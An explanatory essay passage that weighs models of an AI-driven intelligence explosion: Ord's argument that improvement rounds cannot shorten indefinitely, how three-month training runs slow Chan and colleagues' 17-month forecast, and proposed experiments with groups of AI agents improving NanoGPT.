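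Ord illustrates the alternative with an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers taking over the work of speeding up computers. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year and the third takes half a year, and speed becomes infinite after four years.

If no round can take less than three months, the first four doublings still finish after three years and nine months. The fifth takes three months instead of six weeks, so after four years computers are 32 times as fast as at the start, not infinitely fast. Speed then doubles every three months and reaches 512 times the original after five years. Growth is still extremely fast, but its rate is now constant.

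Ord shows that a true singularity requires rounds of improvement to shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Halving the length each time, from 1 year to 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, is fast enough because the total never exceeds two years. Shortening the rounds from 1 year to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on is too slow, because the total grows without limit. The size of each improvement matters much less, since even adding the same amount in every round is enough if the rounds shorten quickly enough.

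Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds can become arbitrarily short. Some rounds, such as rewriting the software around a finished model, take seconds, but they improve only a small part of the system and would probably soon stop producing gains. Developing a better way to train models takes months, and replacing today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades. He finds it plausible that growth would accelerate while AI shortened the rounds, continue at a fast but steady rate once they could get no shorter, and finally level off.

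### Three-month training runs

Chan and colleagues expect three-month training runs to be the most important of these delays. The next table illustrates how this delay affects their 17-month calculation. λ, β and the initial doubling time of 4.5 months stay the same, but AI researchers benefit from better software only when a new system is ready.

| When AI researchers get better software | Software 10 times better | 1,000 times better | 1 million times better |
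|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 months | 16 months | 17 months |
| Every month | 11 months | 20 months | 23 months |
| Every three months | 14 months | 26 months | 33 months |
| Never (software keeps doubling every 4.5 months) | 15 months | 45 months | 90 months |

With three-month rounds, the acceleration is weaker but still substantial. Software becomes 1,000 times better in 26 months instead of 45. The pace of progress is affected more, taking about three years to reach ten times today's. By then software would have to be about 10 million times better, which is beyond the lowest limit in Forethought's range, so software might reach its limits before progress gets that fast.

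These figures are also generous, because they assume each new system includes every discovery made before its release. In practice, a company would have to choose most of its training methods before the run began.

A company can get around the delay mainly by improving a system after its initial training or by shortening the training. If training becomes ten times as efficient, the company can repeat a three-month run in nine days. But the new system will be no more capable than the old one, so the company has to divide its efficiency gains between faster rounds and better systems. Ord notes that Eth and Davidson considered a series of ever shorter runs, which could in principle produce a singularity, but that they did not suggest the series could continue forever.

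Training is also only part of a round. If a tenth of a three-month round is spent on steps that can't be shortened, such as waiting for a safety test, the round will always take at least nine days. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which *The Novelty Bottleneck* takes from computer science. Under this law, the part of a job that must be done in sequence limits how much the whole job can speed up. Its formula is the same as the earlier one for machines with a finite speed when σ is 0.5.

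Gustafson's law, which *The Novelty Bottleneck* also cites, gives more reason for hope. People with more computers often take on a bigger problem instead of finishing the old one sooner. Similarly, a company that can't shorten its rounds could still test many more ideas in each one. Ord's analysis allows for this, since the improvement in each round can keep growing.

### The next tenfold gain

The equations can still be useful. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects AI capabilities to become infinite, but he argues that a model of explosive growth could usefully describe the start of a process that later levels off, as exponential models often do. It might fit for only a short time but cover a very large range of capabilities.

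The 17-month calculation illustrates this. Its exact solution becomes infinite after 16.6 months, but software is already ten times better after about 10 months and a thousand times better after 15.5. If the equation failed only after that, it would still be right about the first 15.5 months, even though software would never become infinitely good.

Over the next tenfold gain, however, the equation's forecast differs little from a continuation of the current trend. Software would become ten times better in 10 months with instant feedback and in 15 months with none. The forecasts differ widely only for larger gains, where the assumptions about λ, σ and the length of a round are also least reliable.

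An infinite result can also be harmless if it comes from how people measure capability. Ord gives the example of the average time between a system's mistakes, which becomes infinite when the system stops making any. He thinks METR's time horizon is similar. It could become infinite if AI systems became perfectly reliable at the test's tasks, even if they still lacked other abilities.

The main predictions therefore depend on the equations to very different degrees.

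| Prediction | Range over which the equations have to hold |
|---|---|
| AI progress would not keep accelerating by itself today (Cunningham and colleagues) | small changes from today |
| American income is 3% above trend around 2040 (Jones and Tonetti) | people's share of tasks falls from 19% to about 14% |
| AI progress is ten times as fast after 17 months (Chan and colleagues) | software and the AI workforce grow about 370-fold |
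| Growth eventually settles at 19% a year (Jones and Tonetti) | people's share of tasks falls almost to zero |
| The economy reaches a singularity within six years (Davidson and colleagues) | output and technology grow without limit |

Davidson and colleagues' date could hold even if the equations fail at extreme values, since most of the six years would probably pass before then. A failure near the start, such as a σ well below 1, would affect the date more.

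Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion needs the least extrapolation but is the least informative about the future. Ord shows that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about the equation. For instance, if monthly growth rose from 10 to 20 to 30 per cent and so on, capability would grow faster than any exponential but never become infinite. He still counts such measurements as evidence, and suggests requiring leading AI companies to report how long their rounds take.

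### Testing the equations on new data

A good test would fit a model to one set of data and then check its predictions against a different set. Neither Chan and colleagues nor Ord cites such a test for any of these models, although others may have run one.

Jones and Tonetti's historical estimates allow a rough check of one input. If automation had continued at its pre-1975 pace, people would have done 21 per cent of tasks in 2023, close to the estimate of 19 per cent. But ChatGPT produced all the estimates in the same exercise, and they include no period of rapid growth that could test the other models.

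Trammell proposes an experiment that would come closer. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training NanoGPT more efficiently, and measure each group's progress over a fixed period. If λ were a constant 0.5, then 10 agents would make discoveries 3.2 times as fast as one, 100 agents 10 times as fast and 1,000 agents 32 times as fast. If the problem could occupy only 100 agents at once, 1,000 agents would make discoveries no faster than 100.

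The groups would all have to start from the same version of NanoGPT. Otherwise, the results couldn't separate the difficulty of working in parallel from the difficulty of finding further improvements. Trammell also wants to measure how many more agents can work usefully together when they have better coordination tools. That would give a first estimate of how quickly P can grow, which he says researchers have barely studied.

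Past improvements to NanoGPT could provide further evidence. If most of them work equally well without the others, many researchers could have found them at the same time, but if each one helps only after the previous one is in place, a larger team would still have had to find them in order.
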